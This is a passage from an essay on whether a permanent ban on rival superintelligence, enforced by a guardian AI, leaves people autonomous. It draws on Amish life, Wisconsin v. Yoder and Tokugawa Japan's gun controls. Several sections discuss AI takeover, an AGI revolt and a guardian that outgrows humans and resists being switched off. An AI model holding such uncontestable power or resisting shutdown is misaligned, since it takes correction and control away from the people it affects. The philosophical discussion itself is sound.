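A ceiling on self-improvement would keep people below the guardian's level, just as a shortage of resources would. A woman who owned ten galaxies but was not allowed to make herself more intelligent would be as unable to reach that level as a woman who had permission but owned only a small planet. A guardian could therefore give people as many galaxies as they wanted without answering Nesov's complaint. Even if it let them improve themselves, it might keep growing to stay ahead, as KH's enforcer would, so people could become enormously capable without ever becoming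 its equals.

Nesov's argument gives no reason to oppose a narrow ban on building separate AIs if people remain free to enhance themselves. But such a ban is unlikely to stay narrow forever, because gradual enhancement could lead to the same kind of mind as the banned AIs.

His argument also does not count against a long temporary ban. Nesov favours one, and suggests that people could do better by waiting perhaps 1,000 years before allowing AI to improve itself rapidly. He thinks that people would cause nearly all the other serious dangers in that period, and that if they could coordinate a pause, they could probably prevent those dangers too. This inference is doubtful, because people who can count chips in data centres may not be able to stop someone from making a virus in a small laboratory.

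People alive today might die before the benefits arrived. Nesov replies that they could have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived later. He suggests that since few people choose this, few of those who want AI soon in order to live longer take their own argument seriously. But one commenter on his post said he didn't choose it because nobody can yet revive a frozen mouse and he doubted that his own conscious experience would resume.

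The best reply to Nesov is that a limit on growth can protect people from one another. If one person could become as powerful as a guardian, she could dominate neighbours who grew more slowly or didn't want to grow at all. The Amish act on a milder version of this concern when they keep everyone to the speed of a buggy. But this reply is a better argument for a limit that rises for everyone together than for one that never rises.

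### If the forbidden technology would end development

If a rival superintelligence would kill everyone or take permanent control, most of the case against banning it would disappear. Once someone built it, people would have no chance to solve new problems or reach technological maturity, and they would have at most Nesov's tiny share of the universe. Kurzweil's objection would remain, because higher stakes don't make a ban easier to enforce. But people would have reason to accept more intrusive enforcement, and to prefer an imperfectly enforced ban to none.

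Deutsch rejects the supposition and tells Walker that AGIs would be people with rights, whom society should bring up as members, much as it brings up children. He guesses that at most about one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society, and thinks people could do even better with AGIs. He thinks the most plausible route to disaster is a slave revolt by AGIs whose makers tried to force them to obey. He also thinks a creative mind must be able to change its values. If he is right, a guardian that could never change its goals would not be fully creative, and might eventually fall behind the people it was supposed to limit.

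Harris asks Deutsch about a machine that thinks a million times faster than people, doing 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch answers that slower machines would come first, and that people could use the same hardware to extend their own brains. Harris says a superintelligence might be easier to build than a brain implant. Deutsch finds this somewhat implausible, and says that even then its values would differ from ours only as much as those of our descendants in 20,000 years might. But a superintelligence would share the planet with us, unlike those descendants, so a difference in values could threaten our survival.

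Deutsch also grants that somebody could build an AI with a disastrous goal, and that society's safeguards are imperfect. His opposition to banning AI therefore depends on how likely he thinks such a disaster is. Someone who thinks it is much more likely could accept his whole argument about static societies and still support a ban.

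## When a limit counts as voluntary

A guardian would limit people who had never asked for a limit. Whether they could still be autonomous depends on the test of autonomy used. Under one test, people need enough worthwhile options. Under another, no one can hold unchecked power over them. Under a third, they must have agreed to the limit, known the alternatives and be able to leave. Amish rules and a guardian's ban do well on different tests.

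### Enough worthwhile options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as partly the author of her own life. She needs certain mental abilities, independence from other people's coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz explains the last condition with two imaginary people who make decisions all day but cannot shape their lives. A man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there, with enough food. He can decide when to eat or sleep, but none of his decisions matters much. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. All her decisions matter because a wrong one could kill her, so she never gets to do anything except survive.

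Raz requires only an adequate range of options, so people don't lose their autonomy whenever one disappears. He also thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A narrow ban on superintelligence can easily leave an adequate range of good options. People forbidden to build one can still become nurses or violin makers, raise children, or start a religion. The ban might even protect their options, if AI would otherwise take over most of the work that people find worthwhile. A ban that spread to brain research and computing would close off more careers, but it would have to spread a long way before it left anyone in the position of the man in the pit.

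The test is harder to apply to the Amish. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) studied the settlement around Geauga County in northeast Ohio. They counted 168 descriptions of men's occupations in its 1993 directory, up from 104 in 1973. But about 60 percent of the men worked in factories, lumber or construction, and women had fewer choices. Most people may well be able to build a good life from farming, crafts, family and worship, but a girl who loves mathematics may find nothing that suits her. Whether she has an adequate range of options depends largely on whether those outside the church count as hers.

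Raz's condition of independence is more awkward for a guardian, because someone with plenty of options can still be subject to another's will.

### Whether anyone holds unchecked power

Pettit's test is whether a limit subjects you to another person's will, so he doesn't object to every kind of interference. In his example from *On the People's Terms* (2012), you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and make him promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When you ask for it tonight, he refuses. He is interfering with you, but he doesn't dominate you, because you set the terms and can get the key back tomorrow.

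An Amish congregation somewhat resembles this friend. A man whose church refuses him a telephone had a vote on the rule and can raise the matter again at the next review. But he has only some of the control, and a bishop who manages the agenda has more. Pettit also wants individuals to be able to contest a decision, since a majority can dominate a minority. A woman who thinks her congregation has shunned her unfairly has few places to appeal, because American courts mostly stay out of church discipline.

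A guardian would be like a friend who kept the key forever. However kind it was, it would fail Pettit's test unless people could contest its power, perhaps through a human court that could order it to allow a particular experiment. But if the guardian obeyed the court only because of its present goals, people would be relying on its continued goodwill. A government also obeys courts only because officials are willing to, but unlike a guardian with its own robots, it needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who can refuse.

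An off switch would give people real control, but they could then turn the guardian off and build the rival AI it exists to prevent. A very slow switch, which worked only after large majorities had asked for it several times over fifty years, might reduce this conflict. No terrorist or reckless company could use it, but the population as a whole could eventually turn the guardian off. It would also give anyone who wanted a rival AI a reason to manipulate voters for fifty years.

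*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* considers optional services for its galaxy, including a system through which people could jointly request new services from the AIs. Such a system would not answer Pettit's objection if people could request anything except an end to the ban.

### What an Amish vow involves

Few people consent to the rules they live under as explicitly as the Amish do. They baptise only people old enough to decide for themselves, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Those being baptised vow to obey the Ordnung, the church's rules. Because the Ordnung changes, the vow also covers rules that don't exist yet, but members get to vote on those rules.

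From about the age of 16, Amish teenagers spend much of their free time with other young people, in a period called Rumspringa, or "running around". The church can't excommunicate them because they haven't joined it. Some buy cars or go to parties, but many do little more than sing hymns and play volleyball, and most still live with their parents. They may learn a lot about the outside world's entertainments but little about its universities or professions. They probably learn more at work. Greksa and Korbin note that young men in factories have non-Amish colleagues, and that young women often work outside the community before they marry. They therefore meet outsiders during the same years in which they have to decide whether to be baptized.

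People who decide against joining the Amish church lose some contact with their families and some of their community's support. People who join and later leave face excommunication and shunning, which can cut them off completely. This difference makes the arrangement fairer, because people lose much less by refusing the promise than by breaking it. But they make the main decision at an age when few people know what they will want at 40. Amish couples must be baptised before they can marry in the church, and they typically marry at about 21. A 20-year-old who is in love with a church member therefore has a strong reason to take the vow, regardless of her views on the church's technology limits.

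### What retention rates measure

Most Amish children join the church. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that about 85 percent of people born Amish remain Amish, based on directories covering about 263,000 people, roughly 90 percent of the Amish population at the time. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* reports that, on average, 85 percent or more of Amish children join the church as young adults.

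The proportion who leave has fallen sharply in at least some places. Greksa and Korbin used the 1993 Geauga directory to find out what had become of 3,768 adult children. They excluded the oldest and youngest from this comparison:

| Year of birth | Men no longer Amish | Women no longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

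These figures may slightly overstate how many left. For 29 percent of the people classed as non-Amish, the parents had given no information and the directory had no entry, so some may have been Amish in another settlement. But the youngest group were only 25 to 35, and a few may have left later. The directory also doesn't distinguish people who never joined from those who joined and then left, although only the second group would have faced shunning.

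Retention also varies between branches of the Amish. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, which takes its figures from a book by Charles Hurst and David McConnell, reports that in Ohio in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 percent of their children, the Old Order 86 percent and the New Order 60 percent. The Associated Press article *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, which covers a 2013 book co-written by Donald Kraybill, reports that nationally fewer than 6 percent of children leave the more traditional groups, while about half leave the most progressive ones.

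The strictest churches have the highest retention, but that doesn't mean their members are the most willing. Kraybill's explanation is that strict groups tend to live in secluded places, and their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. Children in progressive groups can move to a similar church that allows cars without changing their lives much.

The fall in defection among the Geauga Amish is better evidence of consent, because it happened while young people were meeting more outsiders. Greksa and Korbin suggest that this contact may have helped them judge both ways of life, and that most preferred their own. They also suggest that the outside world has changed faster than the Amish have, and that the growing contrast may have strengthened Amish identity. But that contrast would also make leaving harder. That difficulty would help explain both the fall over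 time and the difference between strict and progressive churches, so it seems unwise to read the fall mainly as growing approval of the rules.

In 60 percent of Geauga families whose eldest child had left the Amish, at least one younger child had also left, compared with 15 percent of families whose eldest had stayed. The parents in the first group may have passed on Amish values less successfully, but a child who has left can also show younger siblings what life outside is like. A researcher's preliminary results, reported in Amish America's *Why do Amish people leave their communities?*, similarly suggest that close friendships with non-Amish co-workers play a large part in leaving. If so, some of the people who stay might have left if they had known an outsider well.

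Hardly anyone raised outside the Amish chooses to join them. Amish America's *Study* summarises a paper in which Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff found only 154 people from outside the Amish and closely related groups who had joined in nearly a century. They made up about 0.15 percent of baptised members in 2010, and many later left. This suggests that growing up with the rules strongly affects whether people accept them. It is not strong evidence that the rules themselves put outsiders off, because the Amish don't generally seek converts and newcomers usually have to learn a German dialect. A small network of churches in Maine that worships in English accounts for 24 of the 154.

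### The right to leave school at fourteen

Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade, when children are about 14. This makes it easier to raise them as Amish but harder for them to prepare for any other life. In the late 1960s, three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, refused to send their children to high school, although state law required attendance until 16. A county court fined them $5 each.

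In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to practise one's religion prevented the state from forcing the Amish parents in the case to send their children to high school until 16. Expert witnesses had testified that high school would take Amish teenagers away from their community just when they were growing into it, and could eventually destroy the Old Order church. The state had little to gain from one or two more years of school, since the Amish already accepted eight and then taught their children farming and household work.

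The Court said that probably few other groups could make such a convincing case. It also limited the protection to religious ways of life. Someone who rejected modern values on philosophical grounds, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not qualify. The ruling would therefore give little help to a secular community that wanted to raise its children without AI.

Wisconsin argued that the exemption might prevent children from making an intelligent choice between Amish life and the outside world. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, answered that two more years of compulsory school would also influence a child's religious future. He found no specific evidence of how many people left the Amish, and no sign that those who did became a burden on society. Justice White joined the opinion but found the case close. He pointed out that some Amish children might want to become nuclear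 physicists or ballet dancers. He also said he would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's without asking what the children wanted. Only one of them, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said that her religion was her only reason for not going to school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling for her father. He wanted new hearings in the other two fathers' cases so that their children, Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller, could be heard. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition. He cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30 percent of its young people, and reports of rates as high as 50 percent elsewhere.

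The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents without regard to the children's wishes, so those wishes were not at issue. It did not decide what should happen if an Amish child wanted to attend high school and the parents refused.

Douglas was right that the children had the most to lose, but a hearing is a weak way to protect them. Frieda was answering questions in a case against her own father, and she had never been to high school. Even if she answered sincerely, the court could learn little about what she would have wanted after seeing more of the alternatives.

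### A child's open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives a stronger version of Douglas's complaint in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), which discusses the Amish school cases. He says that adults must hold some rights in trust for children until they are old enough to exercise them. A six-year-old can't choose a career, but her parents can do things now that will leave her without a choice at 20. Feinberg wants education to leave her as many opportunities as possible, so that she can later choose a life that suits her abilities and character.

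Parents can't keep every future open for a child. A girl who grows up on an Amish farm learns a German dialect and can run a household by 16, while a girl who spends her childhood training as a gymnast learns other skills and misses the chance to learn these. Burger made a related point when he denied that two more years of school would be neutral. It seems more reasonable to ask, in Raz's spirit, that parents leave a child with enough options. An eighth-grade education makes it hard to become a physicist, and a woman who leaves the Amish at 20 is at a serious disadvantage, but she can still study for a high-school equivalency exam and start late.

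Chandran Kukathas would ask even less of parents. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues from individuals' freedom of association that a community has authority over its members only because they go along with it, and that outsiders shouldn't make it prepare children for other ways of life. Its members must be free to leave, however, and he adds that this freedom has substance only if a wider society will take them in.

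William Galston also defends the Amish, but he thinks a formal right to leave isn't enough. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he says people must also know about other ways of life, be able to judge them, be free from anything like brainwashing, and be capable of living in at least one of them. The Amish roughly meet these conditions. They can read and see how their neighbours live, and other employers want carpenters and builders. Brainwashing is harder to assess. The fathers in Wisconsin believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation, and a teenager who believes the same about leaving may not feel that she has a choice. But many other religions teach children something similar.

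### People born in a human domain

The founders of KH's sealed galaxy would consent at least as clearly as an Amish adult does, and they would already know what life without AGI was like. They would know much less about the life they were giving up, but nobody could describe that reliably in advance.

The founders would soon be a minority of those who had lived under the ban. If the population stayed the same size and everyone lived for 80 years, the founders would make up about 44 percent of everyone who had lived there after 100 years, about 7 percent after 1,000 years, and fewer than one in 12,000 after a million years. A permanent ban would therefore apply almost entirely to people who had never agreed to it.

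Their children would be worse off than Amish children in two ways. They couldn't leave, because the galaxy would have no wider society of the kind Kukathas requires. They also probably couldn't observe life outside, so they wouldn't meet Galston's condition of knowing about other ways of life. An Amish boy can ask a driver what it's like to own a car. These children might read in history books that most of humanity had chosen to live with AI, but they could never find out whether those people were flourishing or dead.

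KH gives a moral reason for the galaxy that also applies to these children. It argues that each existing person has a unique range of projects and ways of thinking that could grow out of them, and that people should agree to respect this in one another. KH gives much less weight to merely possible people. The founders' great-grandchildren are merely possible when the founders choose, but once born they have the same claim to respect that was the reason for offering the founders a choice.

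The guardian could make the same offer to everyone at 18. This would require a way out of the galaxy but not necessarily a way back in, so people could leave without bringing foreign ideas or machines to those who stayed. They would still know almost nothing about the alternative unless somebody told them what was outside. That would probably have to be an AI, though the founders moved partly to keep AI from influencing their decisions. Choosing between the unknown and the only home they have ever had isn't a very good choice, but it is better than having none. A 100-year ban would help in a different way, because many of the people born under it would live to see it end. KH suggests that people might prefer this version so that they could remain open to AI after thinking about it for much longer.

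### Laws that nobody chose

A defender of the sealed galaxy can answer that everyone is born under laws they didn't choose. People born in France never agreed to the ban on private ownership of nuclear weapons, and few French adults feel less free because of it. David Hume made a similar point about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Some philosophers had claimed that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language can't really choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to get off. Staying on the ship doesn't mean the man consents to the captain's authority.

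If Hume is right, ordinary laws don't get their legitimacy from the consent of later generations, and a guardian's ban isn't illegitimate merely because it lacks that consent. The ban on private nuclear weapons is legitimate mainly because one owner could kill a million other people, and that reason applies equally to people who never accepted the ban. Being unable to leave doesn't matter much here either, since no country would let an immigrant keep a nuclear bomb. A ban on superintelligence could have the same justification. It would not be voluntary for people born in the galaxy, but they could still be autonomous in Raz's sense.

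The comparison is weaker on control. French voters could repeal their ban, even if they are unlikely to want to, while the galaxy's inhabitants couldn't repeal theirs. The police and judges who enforce the French ban also have to obey it, whereas the guardian would itself be the kind of machine the galaxy's ban forbids.

The limits also differ in what people give up. A private nuclear bomb would add almost nothing to its owner's life, whereas an advanced AI might cure a woman's child of cancer. She could fairly ask whether the danger was still great enough to justify the loss. A French citizen who doubts the danger of nuclear weapons can read about Hiroshima, study the physics and argue with the experts. A woman born in the galaxy 10,000 years after its founding could rely only on the founders' fears, and the guardian would stop her from doing the research that might show whether they were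 still justified.

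## Whether Tokugawa Japan gave up the gun

A ceiling that people accept at first may fail once the forbidden technology becomes tempting enough. People who think such limits can last have often cited Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. According to a popular account, the Japanese gave up some of the best guns in the world and went back to swords for more than two centuries. Historians of Japan mostly reject this account, although parts of it are true.

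### Perrin's claim

The account comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College. According to an essay from the Nippon Foundation, he became interested in the subject as a soldier in the Korean War, when he learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before the Americans did. He had thought of samurai as warriors with two swords, and he wondered what had become of the guns.

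Portuguese traders landed on the island of Tanegashima with guns in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making their own. According to Perrin's figures, cited in Watt's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), one side brought 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575, and an army invading Korea 20 years later had 40,000. Perrin believed that Japan by then probably had more and better guns than any European country, though it did not lead in cannon.

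In Perrin's telling, the samurai turned against a weapon that let a hastily trained peasant kill a swordsman with a lifetime of practice. The shogun's government, or shogunate, never formally banned guns, as Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted, but it gradually cut off the supply. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy that partly defends Perrin, describes how. In 1607 the shogunate ordered gunmakers to move to Nagahama and get its approval for every order. It approved hardly any except its own, but paid the gunmakers even when they had no work, so they had less reason to cheat. For most of the eighteenth century, it ordered about 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next. At that rate, equipping the 10,000 gunners of 1575 would have taken 70 years. Perrin concluded that guns all but vanished after 1637, when a great rebellion broke out in the southwest.

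Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind. lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* quotes his thesis that a civilised country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and succeeded. He was arguing against the belief that once people know how to do something, such as altering DNA, they inevitably will. In a passage reprinted in RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb*, he wrote that progress is "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop". He granted that guns were "no exact analogy" for nuclear weapons, but the Nippon Foundation essay quotes him calling Japan's experiment a model for the whole world.

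The historian Watt doubted that one oddity from a closed feudal country at peace could prove that people can control technology, or that it supported Perrin's further claim that a country can prosper without economic growth. The story spread anyway, and a course sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) asks what people can learn from Japan about saving themselves from "destruction and dehumanization".

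Perrin claims that guns almost disappeared, that the government regulated them, that people stopped fighting wars with them, and that gunmakers stopped improving them. Guns did not disappear, but the other three claims are at least partly true.

### The guns that stayed in the villages

Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) reviews what Japanese historians have found since the 1980s. Popular accounts often begin with a 1588 order by Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took over. Its first article told villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. But the second article mentioned only swords, and the order was mainly about who could carry swords, because wearing a pair marked a man as a samurai. Other orders let villagers keep guns for use against boars, deer, monkeys and other pests. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, villagers apparently could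 own guns but not fire them.

Local records from the Tokugawa period list a great many guns in villagers' hands:

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto (major parts of the domain) | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto (major parts of the domain) | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |
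| Mibu | 1863 | 158 |

In Matsumoto the villagers had at least five times as many guns as the samurai, who had only 200. The Shiiba villages had 955 households in 1745, or nearly one gun for every two households. The Kumamoto count rose by a third during the years when Perrin thought guns were vanishing, though some of the increase may reflect more careful counting.

The aftermath of the rebellion of 1637 is even harder to reconcile with his account. An estimated 14,000 villagers rose against the regional lords of two territories, called domains, and government forces killed most of them along with their families. The lord of one domain, Karatsu, took 324 guns from the remaining rebels in his area, then lost his position for failing to prevent the uprising. The rebellion gave the central government an excellent excuse to keep the guns if it wanted to rid the country of them, but the new lord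 it had appointed gave them back in 1639.

Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, reports estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any given time. Howell points out in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that this range is based on the size of the samurai population, so the true number could be far higher.

Perrin had a witness in John Rodgers, a US Navy commander who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and wrote that the people there "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms". But Rodgers was a foreigner visiting one island, and the village records are much better evidence. The blogger who defends Perrin suspects that historians noticed his mistakes about why Japan abandoned guns and wrongly inferred that it never did. This defence fails because the historians' case rests on counts of guns, which don't depend on Perrin's account of the causes.

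### Licences and an agreement not to shoot

The claim that Japan regulated guns is well supported. A village gun nominally belonged to the domain, which kept a register, but the villagers controlled it from day to day. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep using his gun for another year. The villagers judged him selfish and gave the gun to someone they trusted more. In another village, people sealed a gun that nobody used any more. Villagers had to tell the domain when they needed to repair or replace a gun. In Sanbagawa, a village that Howell studied in the hinterland of Edo (now Tokyo), the headman promised in 1839 to collect one class of licensed guns at his house for safekeeping each winter.

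People got around the system. Shortly before an inspection that year, Sanbagawa counted 94 guns, and then a recount found six more. Inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages in the region around Edo. Some lords also evaded the rules. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftspeople to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden gun works in his domain.

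Limits on shooting people held much better than limits on owning guns. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto reports that some villages with hundreds of weapons held back because they feared the government's response. Villagers also now had less reason to fight, since courts could settle their disputes and the domains dealt with outlaws.

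Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that they would not shoot each other. Villagers who rose against a lord usually wanted something like lower taxes and rarely meant to overthrow him. If they brought guns, they fired them as signals. A lord who shot at villagers risked losing his legitimacy with them, and by the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to shoot unless the villagers had used guns too. The rebellion of 1637, when both sides shot to kill, was a rare exception. According to Samurai Archives, none of the many accounts of street brawls from the period mentions anyone shooting another person.

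This achievement is more modest than the one Perrin described, but may be more useful as an example. People kept a dangerous tool and mostly avoided its most harmful use. The shogunate imposed part of this restraint by threatening massacres. The rest depended on lords and villagers needing each other, since a lord lived on his villagers' taxes. A rule about use suits guns better than it would suit superintelligence, because a society can survive a few people misusing guns.

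The restraint also depended on villagers feeling reasonably safe. Howell argues that for most of the period, they regarded guns as farm tools. From the 1840s, guns clearly became weapons again, as people grew anxious about masterless samurai, commoners missing from the official registers, and others who seemed to threaten rural order. In 1864, in response to an official order, Sanbagawa promised to mobilise two hunters and twelve other gun holders, whose licences were for killing game and protecting crops.

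### Peace without renunciation

Perrin is right that the Japanese hardly used guns in war for two centuries, but they fought almost no wars in that period. To show that they had given up the gun as a weapon, he would need an example of an army that had guns but went into battle without them, and the long peace provides none.

The shogunate evidently expected to use guns if war came. Records from 1633 show that the lord of Mibu had to keep 80 of them in store to hand over in an emergency. The samurai still liked guns, too. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, finds them in the warrior elite's weddings, funerals, hunting parades and New Year celebrations. Thousands of old guns were still in storehouses after the shogunate fell in 1868. The new government fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai.

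### Why gun design stood still

The standard Japanese gun was the matchlock, which uses a smouldering cord to light the powder. MLIT notes that it remained dominant in Japan for more than three centuries, while newer designs gradually replaced it in the West. One of these was the flintlock, which strikes a flint to make a spark. Japanese gunsmiths knew about flintlocks and occasionally made them. Dutch traders offered flintlock pistols to a shogun, but according to Perrin he was not interested.

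Improvement didn't stop completely. The gunsmiths of Kunitomo, one of the main centres of production, gradually made their barrels narrower and lighter and added new parts such as screws to the firing mechanism. But these were refinements to an old kind of gun, and Japan missed the larger changes.

Alexander Astroth, whom lupusyonderboy quotes, argues that the shogunate deliberately ended both the manufacture of guns and innovation in them. In his account, it stopped the regional lords from getting guns at home or abroad, and once the lords were weak, it had no need to make many itself. The historians Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman attribute the decline mainly to peace. Totman writes that guns "went out of style because war ended", and Lorge argues that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant.

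Astroth has the better case on production. The gunsmiths of Sakai, another large centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653, nearly forty years after the last major war between lords. Output then fell steeply in the decades when the government tightened its licensing. If peace alone had destroyed the market, output should have fallen sooner. Some people also still wanted guns. Farmers needed them against boars, and the lord of Sendai hid a gun works, presumably because he had a use for its guns.

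Peace seems the better explanation for the lack of new designs. A farmer who wants to frighten deer has little reason to pay for a faster or more reliable gun, and a samurai who only carries his in parades has even less. Matchlocks may also have had less recoil. European states kept adopting new weapons partly because their enemies did, but no Japanese lord was fighting a war. Probably few people wanted a better gun, and the rules made it hard for anyone who did to get one. The two explanations overlap, since the shogunate kept the peace partly by keeping the lords weak.

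Japan is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling can withstand strong military temptation. For most of the period, the temptation was slight.

### The warships of 1853

That changed when foreign powers became a threat. Ahmad recounts in Al Hakam that the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived on 8 July 1853 with ships carrying the biggest cannon the Japanese had seen. Tokugawa Nariaki, of the Mito domain, sent the government a memorial on coastal defence. Miwa (2015), in *Perry's White Flags Revisited*, describes it as a scathing attack on Perry for violating Japan's policy of seclusion by entering Edo Bay. But the government lacked the weapons to enforce that policy, and in 1854 it signed a treaty that opened ports to American ships.

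Some Japanese gunners had already begun to learn Western methods after Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and the shogunate later joined in. According to a lecture by Hoya, of the University of Tokyo, it planned in 1855 to make 10,000 small arms, and gunnery teachers working under contract made 8,000 in 1861. Most were copies of a Dutch musket that was already going out of date, because Western armies were switching to rifles, whose grooved barrels made them much more accurate. In a test Hoya cites, 20 people fired 10 shots each at a target 20 feet wide. At 100 yards, muskets hit it 149 times out of 200 and rifles 189 times. At 400 yards, muskets hit it 9 times and rifles 105.

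In 1865 the southern domain of Satsuma held a shooting contest in front of its lord. A matchlock expert and his best pupils mostly missed a metal target 200 yards away, and their few hits left faint white marks. Then an 11-year-old boy fired an American breech-loading rifle. Three of his shots missed the bullseye, but every bullet went halfway into the metal.

Satsuma responded by buying about 6,600 guns, mostly rifles, through the port of Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Another domain, Chōshū, had fought the shogunate in 1866. A samurai who watched its soldiers noted that they loaded their guns from the back, moved quickly from cover to cover, and had no spears. Reformers from these two domains led the new government that defeated the shogunate's forces in the war of 1868–69.

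The limits on guns caused only part of this weakness. Japan had also cut itself off from most foreign trade. Perry threatened Japan with warships and cannon, which better muskets in the villages would not have stopped, and even Perrin thought that Japan's artillery had been inferior at the height of its gunmaking.

Still, the shogunate's experience suggests that a society can recognize a danger and lift its ceiling too late to deal with it. The shogunate could change its own rules whenever it liked, but it could not quickly acquire the factories and skills that other countries had developed in the meantime, and its rivals at home learned faster. This is a serious objection to one country limiting its technology alone. A worldwide ban would avoid this problem if nobody evaded it, and so would KH's sealed galaxy if the guardian kept outsiders away.

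### The disarmament of 1945

After 1868, Japan required licences for military-style guns and restricted the carrying of swords, but civilians could still own both. The general ban on owning them came from the US-led Allied Occupation after the Second World War. Enomoto therefore thinks writers on both sides of the American gun debate are wrong to trace Japan's present gun laws back to 1588. Supporters of gun control admire the long tradition, while David Kopel, who campaigns for gun rights, replies that it took a dictatorship to establish and shouldn't be a model for a democracy.

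In August and September 1945, the occupiers ordered the Japanese government to collect all weapons from ordinary people, some of whom were former soldiers. The government at first resisted, wanting to exempt swords and arguing that the police already had civilian guns registered and under control. The occupiers made only some exceptions, for hunting guns and valuable artistic swords. In November, under pressure from the occupiers, the Ministry of the Interior told the police to inspect every household. In some prefectures, foreign troops also drove around and searched homes. Even the police spread rumours that the troops had special detectors and would court-martial anyone who kept a weapon. Some people gave up their weapons, while others buried them deep underground.

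By the end of March 1946, the authorities had confiscated about 815,000 guns, including 395,891 rifles, 384,212 hunting rifles and 22,994 machine guns. They had also taken 897,786 Japanese swords, 582,106 bayonets and 144,407 spears. The number of guns confiscated was at least four times the usual estimate for all of Tokugawa Japan, though the country had far more people by 1946. Nobody knows how many weapons stayed buried, so we can't tell from these figures what share of people obeyed.

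In June 1946, after consulting the occupiers, the ministry banned civilians from owning guns and swords, but allowed licences for hunting guns and swords of artistic value. A new ordinance replaced the 1946 one in 1950 and was still in force when Japan regained its independence on 28 April 1952. Parliament passed the present law in 1958 and has amended it several times, but has kept the general ban.

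Enomoto argues that force cannot explain why the Japanese public came to support the ban, and calls for more research on the question. The ministry and the police resisted at first but later cooperated and proposed many of the detailed rules. The ban was probably also easier to accept because it required fairly little sacrifice. Hunters could get licences, and the ban applied only to civilians, so the state could still arm its police and, from 1954, its new defence forces. Japan could therefore defend itself without lifting the ban.

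Under the Occupation, the ban was an imposed ceiling, since the Japanese could not replace the power that had demanded it. Since 1952 they have been able to elect a parliament to repeal it, and they have kept it. They had that choice only because the occupiers gave up control after less than seven years. People living under a permanent guardian might support its ban just as strongly, but they could never decide for themselves whether to keep it.

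## Whether a society under a ceiling can still develop

Deutsch and Bostrom fear that a society under a permanent ceiling would stop developing, but a ceiling might stop one kind of development without stopping others. A country's population can grow while its people get no richer, as Japan's did in the seventeenth century. People can also get richer without learning much that is new, make discoveries while living under bad laws, or treat each other better while their incomes stay the same.

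### Mill's stationary state

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill asked what condition people would be in once economic growth ended. He thought it might be an improvement, at least in rich countries, though most earlier economists had dreaded it. Rich countries, in his view, needed smaller families and a fairer distribution of wealth more than extra output. He thought a society could make as much moral and social progress after growth ended as before, and perhaps more, because people would no longer spend their lives trying to get ahead of one another.

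In Mill's stationary economy, population and capital stop growing, but people go on inventing things, and the inventions shorten the working day instead of adding to total wealth. A technology ceiling is different because it stops some of the inventing, while population and capital may go on growing. Mill's argument therefore only partly supports the case for ceilings. It gives a reason to think that people can improve their laws, manners and education without getting richer, but Mill expected new machines to provide much of the free time for doing so.

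That matters less in a society that already has good machines. If people banned superintelligence tomorrow, they would keep their tractors, vaccines and washing machines, and could choose to take more of the benefit as leisure. A ceiling imposed on a village that still ground its grain by hand would leave people with far less time to improve anything.

### Income and population in Tokugawa Japan

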